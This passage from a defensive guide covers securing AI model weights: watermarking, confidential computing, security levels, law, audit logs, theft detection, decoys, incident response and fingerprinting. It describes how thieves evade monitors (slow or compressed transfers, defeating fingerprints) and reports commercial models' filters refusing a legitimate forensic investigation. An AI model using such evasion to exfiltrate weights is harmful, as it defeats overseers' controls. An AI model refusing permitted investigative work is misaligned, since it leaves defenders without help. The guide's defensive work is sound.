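Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. The first was extra training to make the weights harder to compress, but it made them only 3–10% harder.

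Another defence was to keep rearranging the weights mathematically, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo the rearrangement and easily recovered one layer. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may slow a thief down.

They preferred watermarking, which hides a short code in the weights to record when and where a copy was made. Adding the code took a tenth of a second on a single graphics processor, and it survived further training. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it. If the company marked each outside recipient's copy differently, it could trace a leak like Mistral's to one recipient.

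The study also recommends strict upload limits and separate machines for producing images or speech, so that the server holding the language model's weights sends out only text. A related defence is to check that each answer is what the model would have produced, which leaves less room for hidden data. Anthropic (2026) has built a prototype that checks whether outputs in its live service come from a specific set of weights.

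### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

Encrypting the weights in the bucket no longer protects them once a machine loads the model, because anyone who controls that machine can normally read its memory. Confidential computing encrypts the memory too, and decrypts data only inside a protected part of the processor.

In a step called attestation, the processor measures the software it has started and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A separate key service checks the signature and the measurement, and releases the decryption key for the weights only if the machine is genuine and runs approved software.

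This could close a gap that the example company still has. Its release job could encrypt the model before uploading it, so that the registry and the bucket never hold a readable copy. An intruder who took over MLflow would get 140 GB of data they couldn't read. Cloud administrators could no longer read the weights by starting a new machine under the server's identity, because that machine would fail the check. Anyone who can edit the key service's rules could still let it pass, though. Engineers would also lose the ability to download the weights and experiment with them on any machine they liked.

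RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in 2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in the processors on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the machine's main processor for memory protection and code checking, so a flaw there can expose the weights on the graphics processor. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Because the weights must be unencrypted during calculation, the chip is a target for anyone who has physical possession of it.

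Even when a chip runs only approved software, an intruder may be able to leak weights by combining two permitted operations that are harmless separately, such as copying a block of memory and sending out a result. Thiergart and colleagues know of no current product that prevents this. One research design checks the sequence of operations as well as each operation. Another option is to merge the operations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of them leaks anything. This avoids waiting for the chip manufacturer but is harder to build.

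### Work on the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's first draft standard, published in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

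The draft places weights in "enclaves", isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Each enclave stays in one building, and anything above the transfer limit must leave on encrypted disks. Rooms need shielding against radio signals, and two cleared people must be present at all times. The authors concede that the rule on disks might prevent training one model across several sites. They also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

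*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) calls for a US national effort to reach that level. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a broader agenda, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. It ranks a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by other states first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing and audits, which the agenda also recommends, but that interest has less bearing on the hardware rankings.

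Companies are moving more cautiously. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, although Anthropic still planned to finish the first phase of that work. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres.

Even if registry permissions and transfer limits protected the weights perfectly, they would not stop people from sharing the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scale to research ideas, and notes that someone can pass on an important one in a brief conversation.

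### What the law requires

The main European rule, the EU's AI Act, obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

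The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Signatories to the safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers their security should stop, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. For unreleased models, the code's measures include encrypting the weights, restricting and monitoring access, and keeping a secure internal record of every device and location that stores them.

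A model registry doesn't provide that record by itself, because it doesn't track copies stored elsewhere. A company could build the record by adding each copy's location, owner and deletion date to its list of digests.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main security duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law lets developers choose which controls to use. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

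SB 53 also requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a theft that has injured no one may have no duty under this law to report it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. That seems the better rule, because a report made after a stolen model has hurt someone comes too late to help other companies fix the same weakness.

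The example company probably falls outside both sets of duties. A common estimate of training effort is six calculations per parameter per token. If the company trained its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it used 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, calculations. That is below the European threshold and about a sixteenth of the Californian one. With 24 trillion tokens, the same model would exceed the European threshold, so the company should repeat the calculation before each large training run. Anthropic also suggests in its proposal that thresholds may eventually have to depend on what a model can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

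Trade-secret law applies even below these thresholds. In both the US and the EU, it protects information only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. If all 40 users could download the weights and none of them needed to, a thief's lawyer would argue that the owner had not taken such steps.

### Choosing a level

The case for strict controls is that a company can relax rules that prove too tight, but can't undo a leak. Some protections also take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a laboratory can't add secure buildings and chips at short notice.

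Strict controls slow research every day, even if no theft ever happens. Researchers who can't write code in the same environment as the model, or who have to wait for software to be signed, will try fewer ideas. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

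Better tools remove part of this conflict. Most people who work with a model need to ask it questions, evaluate it or train it further, and few need the weight file itself. RAND recommends interfaces that let people do those tasks without being able to copy the weights. The example company did a simple version of this when it had its testers use a running model, and the testers lost very little.

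Competition is harder to deal with. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which don't aim to stop a state that targets the company specifically, but it won't commit to the higher level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic thinks a company that accepted such limits while others didn't might fall behind, and that this would itself be bad for safety.

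This reasoning is strongest when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief who can't steal one will steal another. It is much weaker for whichever company is ahead, since a thief can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. That company also can't judge its security by its own losses alone, because if a stolen model helps someone build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the company's security.

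A small firm can reasonably decide by comparing what a control costs with what it saves on average. Suppose a theft would cost the example company $1.4 million, a tenth of the model's training cost, because the company would still have its own copy. With the probabilities assumed earlier, a second approval would save about $150,000 a year on average. If 20 requests a month each take 45 minutes of staff time at $100 an hour, the approvals cost $18,000 a year. They would be worth having even if thieves took over accounts only a quarter as often as assumed, provided the approvers read the requests.

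The example company should therefore complete SL2 and add a few inexpensive parts of SL3: second approvals for downloads, a transfer limit of around 10 megabits per second, and tools that let people use the model without copying it. It should rent confidential computing if its cloud provider offers it at an affordable price, but shielded rooms and isolated networks would cost more than the model is worth. It should also review the choice every year. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable, so controls that stopped a moderately skilled criminal in 2024 may not stop one now.

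A frontier laboratory should already meet SL3 in full, and should be working towards SL4 for its most capable models whether or not its competitors do. Working towards SL4 means adding hardware transfer limits, encrypting memory and giving far fewer people access to the weights. The laboratory should also start now on the parts of SL5 with the longest lead times, mainly by pressing chip makers for better protection and designing new data centres so that it can isolate them later. These steps slow today's research much less than a full move to SL5 would, and they let the laboratory make that move later if its models need it.

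## Recording access, noticing a theft and responding to it

If the example company's controls fail, its product will keep working as usual. The company will find out about a theft only if it records who reads the weights and somebody checks the record.

### What a useful record contains

An audit log records who did what to which model and when, in a place where those people can't alter it. For a download, each entry needs these fields:

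| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Saturday, 02:14:07 UTC | The order of events |
| Identity | Training job | Whose account to suspend |
| Token number | 83 | Which token to cancel |
| Model version | "assistant", version 7 | What the person took |
| Action | Download | Whether they copied, changed or deleted it |
| Result | Allowed | Whether the attempt worked |
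| Bytes sent | 5 GB | Whether they got the whole file |
| Source address | A testing machine | Where the copy went |

The log should include refused requests, because 30 refusals for one tester's account in a minute may be the first sign of a stolen password. It should record a token's identifying number but never the token itself, which anyone who can read the log could use. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a travel-booking program completes a purchase correctly but its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

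A single log rarely has all of these fields, and the route a file takes determines where they are:

| Route | Where to find the user's name | Where to find the bytes sent and the user's address |
|---|---|---|
| Through the MLflow server | Registry log | Registry log |
| Presigned link | Registry log, when the user requests the link | Storage log |
| Personal storage key | Storage log | Storage log |

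Presigned links make it harder to identify who downloaded a file. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, a link uses the credentials of whoever generated it, so the storage log shows the MLflow server whoever downloads the file. To find the person, an investigator has to search the registry log for a request for that file's link up to five minutes before the download. If someone pasted the link into a chat channel, the person who requested it may not be the one who used it.

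Network logs show where the data went next. Suppose that early on Saturday the registry log shows the training job's account requesting links to all 28 files of version 7. The storage log shows 140 GB going to one of the testing team's machines, and the network log shows that machine sending 35 GB to an unknown outside address over the next eight hours, as fast as the company's transfer limit allows. Each entry could have an innocent explanation, but together they look very much like the theft of a model that somebody first compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Matching entries this way works only if the clocks on all the machines agree.

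### What the common systems record by default

The documentation for open-source MLflow's roles covers permissions but describes no log of users' actions. Uvicorn, the web server that MLflow normally runs on, prints each request's address, path and result, but not the username or the number of bytes. The easiest way to record both is with the reverse proxy that MLflow recommends for production. NGINX, a common choice, logs the address, basic-authentication username, request, result and bytes sent by default. It logs the supplied username even if the password was wrong, so an investigator has to read the username together with the result.

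The proxy can't record the size of a download that goes straight to the bucket. But its log will include requests to list or delete files because, according to MLflow, these pass through the server even if an administrator requires presigned links for every transfer.

MLflow's webhooks can also serve as alerts. MLflow's *Webhooks* lists events for new models, new versions, tags and aliases, but none for downloading or deleting a model. An alert about the "champion" alias includes the time, the model's name and the version, but not who moved the alias or from where. By default, MLflow blocks webhooks to private addresses, so they can't reach an alert system inside the company's network. An administrator can remove that restriction, but it protects the server against request forgery. Reading the proxy's log for requests that move an alias is probably better, since that log includes the username.

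Hugging Face offers audit logs to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Each entry records the person, the action, the time, a rough location and an anonymised address, according to the company's *Audit Logs*. The logs cover events such as deleting a repository, changing someone's role and rotating a token, but not downloading a model. For downloads, the same plans give daily totals for each repository. Organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy a separate log of individual requests, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, but it replaces each user's name with a code that nobody can reverse. A company could see that one account had fetched 50 models in an hour but not whose account it was. This log also leaves out the number of bytes.

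JFrog's *Access Log* shows that Artifactory logs accepted and refused logins, downloads and uploads, each with a username, an address and the type of login. Download and upload sizes are in a separate traffic log that an administrator has to turn on, according to JFrog's *Artifactory Traffic v1/v2 Log Analysis*. One version of the traffic log has no usernames, but a script can match its entries to the access log because both give each request the same trace number. A third log records changes to users and permissions, so it would show an administrator account created by an intruder.

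Neither Amazon nor Google records reads of individual files by default. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* explains that CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, can record each read, write and deletion, but only after someone configures it to. Even then, the records don't appear on CloudTrail's Event history page, so an administrator who looks there may conclude that nobody touched the files. AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event history?* directs users to query the logs instead. Google Cloud's equivalent, the Data Access log, is also off for storage until an administrator enables it.

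| System | Are downloads logged by default? | Names the user? | Shows the size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow alone | Yes, if they pass through the server | No | No |
| MLflow behind NGINX | Yes, if they pass through the server | Yes, with basic authentication | Yes |
| Hugging Face, Team or Enterprise | Daily totals only | No | No |
| Hugging Face, Enterprise Plus with the add-on | Yes, once bought | Only as a code | No |
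| Artifactory | Yes | Yes | With the traffic log on |
| Amazon S3 | No | Yes, once on | Yes, once on |
| Google Cloud Storage | No | Yes, once on | In a separate usage log |

The example company should turn on file-level logging first, because nobody can reconstruct reads that happened before logging was on. Logging would cost about $5 a year at Amazon's usual price of $0.10 per 100,000 events, if the company has 500 downloads a day and each involves 28 files (about 5 million reads a year). The cost might be a few times higher if programs fetch each file in pieces.

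### Keep the logs long enough and out of reach

An intruder who controls the registry can edit the logs on its disk, so the company should send them to a separate account as the server writes them. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, CloudTrail, unlike Amazon's older server access logs, can deliver logs to a bucket in another account and signs them so that an investigator can detect later changes.

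Log retention matters because people often discover intrusions late. A Microsoft storage link that granted too much access was public for almost three years, and Fireworks needed a month to work out what its intruders had reached. Artifactory starts a new file when its permissions log reaches 25 MB and moves the old one to an archive folder. JFrog's *How to get the download history of a given package* warns that searching only the current files gives an incomplete answer. Companies that use JFrog's hosted service should also switch on log collection to keep access to older logs, as JFrog's *Cloud Log Collection* recommends. Keeping logs for a year is a sensible minimum for any registry that holds valuable weights.

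### Three signals of a theft in progress

Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of threat to applications built on language models and suggest what to monitor for each. For theft by an insider or through a badly configured registry, they propose watching for three things:

- downloads of weight files that are much larger than routine requests for a model's record
- unexpected promotion of a version that was not meant for production
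- a jump in outgoing traffic after someone reads a lot of data from the registry

This position paper argues for monitoring but reports no tests. It gives no threshold for what counts as a large download and no estimate of how many thefts the signals would catch or how many false alarms they would cause. The signals are reasonable for a company to try on its own logs, but they are not sufficient reason to buy a monitoring product.

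Large downloads are easy to detect because a model's record is a few kilobytes of text, while one of its files is 5 GB. Size alone doesn't identify a theft, though, because legitimate downloads are just as large. A thief can also request a file in thousands of small pieces, so the company should total the bytes each account downloads over a day and over a month instead of looking at single requests.

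An unexpected promotion can be a sign of theft. Moving an alias copies nothing, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it doesn't cause a theft, but they say it can make one easier. For example, if production machines may read only the promoted version, an intruder on one of them could steal an unreleased model by promoting it first. In their discussion of tampering, they suggest an alert whenever anyone other than the approved release account changes the registry. This is probably the best of their ideas for the example company, because only the release job should ever move "champion". The alert would almost never go off by mistake, and it would catch a replaced model as well as a stolen one.

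Zhang and colleagues describe a traffic signal in which a large read is followed soon after by a transfer out of similar size. This signal is the most convincing when it appears, but a thief can easily avoid it. If the thief compresses the 140 GB model to 10 GB and waits a week before sending it, the transfer no longer matches the read in size or timing.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face offers some evidence that combining signals works. The company first noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the correlation between several alerts revealed the intrusion. By then the intruders had been moving through its clusters for a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this was not the case before. One success also doesn't show how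 many intrusions such a system misses.

### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose the example company's registry handles 500 legitimate downloads a day, of models of all sizes, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes five false alerts a day, or about 1,825 a year. Even if there were one theft a year, which would be a high rate, and the detector had an 80% chance of catching it, only about one alert in 2,300 would be real. At 20 minutes each, checking every alert would take about 600 hours a year. The person checking them would probably start closing alerts unread within a few weeks.

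Improving the detector helps less than reducing the number of downloads it checks. Most of the 500 daily downloads are probably production machines fetching the approved model as they start up. The company can put these on an approved list and run the detector only on the rest. If the list covers 490 downloads a day, the same detector produces about 37 false alerts a year.

The list of exempt downloads has to be narrow. If it covers everything the production account does, a thief who steals that account's credentials can download the weights unnoticed. An exempt download should come from the production network, fetch the version named in the production configuration, and correspond to a machine that actually started. If 490 machines start, there should be 490 downloads, and any beyond that need an explanation.

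The company can reduce false alerts further by requiring a second signal, such as unusual outgoing traffic within a day of the download. Suppose 5% of innocent downloads coincide with such traffic, and the traffic signal also catches 80% of thefts, independently of the first detector.

| Rule | False alerts a year | Chance of catching the theft | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every download | 1,825 | 80% | 0.04% |
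| Check only downloads that are not on the approved list | 37 | 80% | 2% |
| Also require unusual outgoing traffic | 2 | 64% | 26% |

These rates are assumptions, and the second and third rows also assume that the thief's download isn't on the approved list. A company can replace the false-alert figures with its own after a month of logging, but it will rarely have enough thefts to measure the chance of catching one. To estimate that chance, it could have an employee stage a few thefts of a dummy model.

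Requiring two signals misses more thefts, so the company should use both of the narrower rules. An alert with two signals should wake someone up. The other 35 or so alerts, fewer than one a week, can go on a list that someone reviews on Monday morning.

### Decoy models

A decoy is a worthless model that nobody has a reason to download, so almost any download of it is suspicious. The example company could register one as "assistant-next", fill its files with random numbers, and set an alert that goes off when anyone downloads them. A full-size decoy of 140 GB costs about $3 a month to store.

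The decoy's permissions should be looser than those on the real model, "assistant". The 34 users who don't need the weights can't see "assistant" in a search, but the company can let them all read the decoy. A thief with a tester's password then finds one attractive model and sets off the alarm by taking it. The company should also put decoy files in the bucket, because a thief with a storage key may never open MLflow. An alert on those files works only if file-level logging is on.

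The remaining false alarms come from curious colleagues and from scripts that read everything, such as backups. The company can exempt the scripts by name. It can't easily warn colleagues without telling a dishonest one which model to avoid, but an occasional awkward conversation with a curious colleague is a minor drawback.

Decoys work best against thieves who don't know what they are looking for. A thief who finds a token like the one Wiz found, which opened 1,000 private models, will either take everything, including the decoys, or choose by name and may pick a decoy. An insider who works on the model named "assistant" will go straight to it without touching the decoys.

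### What these methods miss

A patient thief can stay below daily thresholds. Copying 1 GB a day takes 140 days for the original model and ten days for a heavily compressed one. Monthly totals help detect theft of the original, but 10 GB spread over ten days may look like ordinary work.

An insider with normal access is even harder to notice. If a training engineer downloads the model every week for work, the download that ends up on a private disk looks the same in the registry's log as the others. MLflow's default READ permission makes this worse because it lets all 40 users download the model, so a download by any of them looks normal. The company would have to monitor what happens to the file after the download, on laptops and other machines, or stop letting people download it at all. An intruder who reads the weights from a production machine's memory leaves no entry in the registry's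 log.

### Responding to a suspected theft

Suppose the two-signal alert wakes the administrator at 03:00 on Saturday, while the testing machine is still sending data to the unknown address. The first thing to do is cut that machine's outside connection, since every minute lets more of the model out. The administrator should leave the machine running, because its memory may contain the intruder's programs and keys. After that, a sensible order is:

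1. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the registry, storage and network logs to locked storage, and save the machine's memory and disk. Rebuilding it first would destroy evidence of what the intruder took.
2. **Revoke tokens and sessions.** Suspend the training job's account and cancel its tokens, including refresh tokens. Then look for accounts and tokens that the intruder may have created. Presigned links that MLflow has already issued can work for another few minutes unless the administrator blocks reads from the bucket.
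3. **Replace cloud credentials and signing keys.** Temporary credentials from Amazon keep working until they expire, even if the company has rebuilt the machine that leaked them. The administrator can add a rule that rejects every session started before the clean-up. If the intruder could have reached the release job, the company also needs a new signing key, and its machines have to stop trusting the old one.
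4. **Compare digests.** Recompute the digest of each stored version and check it against the list kept outside the registry, beginning with the version customers are using. Reading 50 versions of 140 GB takes about two hours at 1 gigabyte per second.
5. **Decide whether the weights left.** Match the three logs, as in the Saturday example, and write down how certain the conclusion is.
6. **Notify.** Tell the managers and lawyers at once, then the police, regulators, customers and suppliers as the law and the contracts require.

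Hugging Face took most of these steps. It replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, hired outside forensic specialists and told the police. Before it knew whether the intruders had reached customers' data, it also advised users to replace their access tokens. That was sensible, because replacing a token takes a user a few minutes and waiting for certainty could have taken weeks.

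#### Working through the evidence

The fifth step takes the longest. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, some of which were decoy activity by the attackers. It used AI agents to rebuild the timeline and list the stolen credentials, and reports that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first sent the attackers' commands to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the stolen credentials outside its network. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. A company as small as the one in the example may have too few log entries to need a model, but it should at least prepare its log searches in advance. AWS publishes sample queries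 for failed requests, deletions and access from other accounts.

Whether the company can rule out theft depends on which logs exist. If the storage log shows that nobody read the weight files during the intrusion, the company can be fairly confident that they are safe. If file-level logging was off, the lack of a download record is very weak evidence that the files are safe, and the company should assume that the intruder took whatever the stolen credentials could read. If a log shows 35 GB leaving the network, the intruder might have taken a quarter of the original files, which would be of little use, or the whole model in compressed form. The saved disk of the testing machine may show which it was.

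### Why nobody can recall a copied model

Cancelling a token stops future requests to the registry but doesn't affect files the thief already has. The thief can load them on a machine with no internet connection, where the owner can neither see nor disable them. A court can order someone to delete a copy only if that person has been identified.

The one exception is an encrypted copy whose key the thief never got. That copy is useless, and blocking further use of the key keeps it that way. This is a good reason to secure the keys early in the response.

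After a theft, the owner can still limit the harm. A thief can search the stolen weights for prompts that bypass the model's safeguards, and those prompts will probably work on the same model in the live product. The owner should therefore release its next version sooner than planned and watch for new kinds of abuse until then. It should also change any passwords or keys that the model might have memorised from its training data.

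### Recognising a leaked model

If a suspicious model turns up online, the company must first find out whether it is a copy of its own. This is fairly easy when it can download the files. A matching digest proves that a file is identical. Rounding or light retraining changes the digest but leaves most of the weights close to the originals, while a separately trained model has completely different weights. A thief can hide the resemblance by rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, though an expert can often undo that.

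If a thief offers the model only through a website, the owner can examine its answers but nothing else. Fingerprinting is meant for this case. Before release, the owner trains the model to give particular answers to a few secret, meaningless questions, and later puts the same questions to the suspected copy. If there are ten questions and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each expected answer, the probability that it gives at least five of them by luck is about 1 in 40 million.

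A fingerprint match is strong evidence that a model is stolen, but a thief can prevent one. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) tested ten recent fingerprinting methods against an attacker who runs a stolen model and wants to avoid detection. Its attacks defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. The absence of a match is therefore only weak evidence that a model is not stolen. Fingerprints are still useful against careless thieves, who may not know about them.

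Unusual abilities and mistakes can help identify a copied model, even if its developers never planned to use them that way. In 2024, the Chinese developers of an image-reading model called MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 accused a team that included Stanford students of presenting it as their own. The students' model could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, which the Chinese team had scanned and labelled itself without publishing the data. It also made similar mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model. A similar style is much weaker evidence, because a model trained on another's answers picks up its style even if nobody stole a file.

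Some developers also watermark the text that a model writes, which helps more with tracing text than with tracing stolen weights. If the owner's serving software adds the mark, text generated by running the stolen weights with other software won't have it. If the mark is in the weights, retraining may remove it. Zhang and colleagues outline how someone could do this gradually enough to avoid alerts, but they did not test the method.

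#### Finding out who leaked it

An ordinary fingerprint is the same in every copy, so it can show whose model leaked but not who leaked it. Identifying the leaker requires giving each recipient a differently marked copy. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked miqu model carried a watermark, but has not explained whether it helped identify the customer. The watermark that Brown and colleagues tested could be used to identify a leaker, though they did not test deliberate removal. Two recipients could also compare their copies to find where the weights differ, then alter those weights to obscure the marks.

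A mark identifies the copy that leaked, but someone may have stolen that copy from an honest recipient. The company should therefore treat the mark as a reason to investigate, not as proof of the recipient's guilt.

Marking also complicates the checks on stored models. Every marked copy has its own digest, so the release job has to sign each one separately and the company has to record which recipient got it. This is manageable for five outside customers but tedious for engineers who download the model every week. The example company should mark the copies it gives to outsiders, whose machines it can't monitor, and rely on its access logs for its own staff. If an unmarked copy then appears online, it probably leaked from inside the company, and the investigation should start with those logs.
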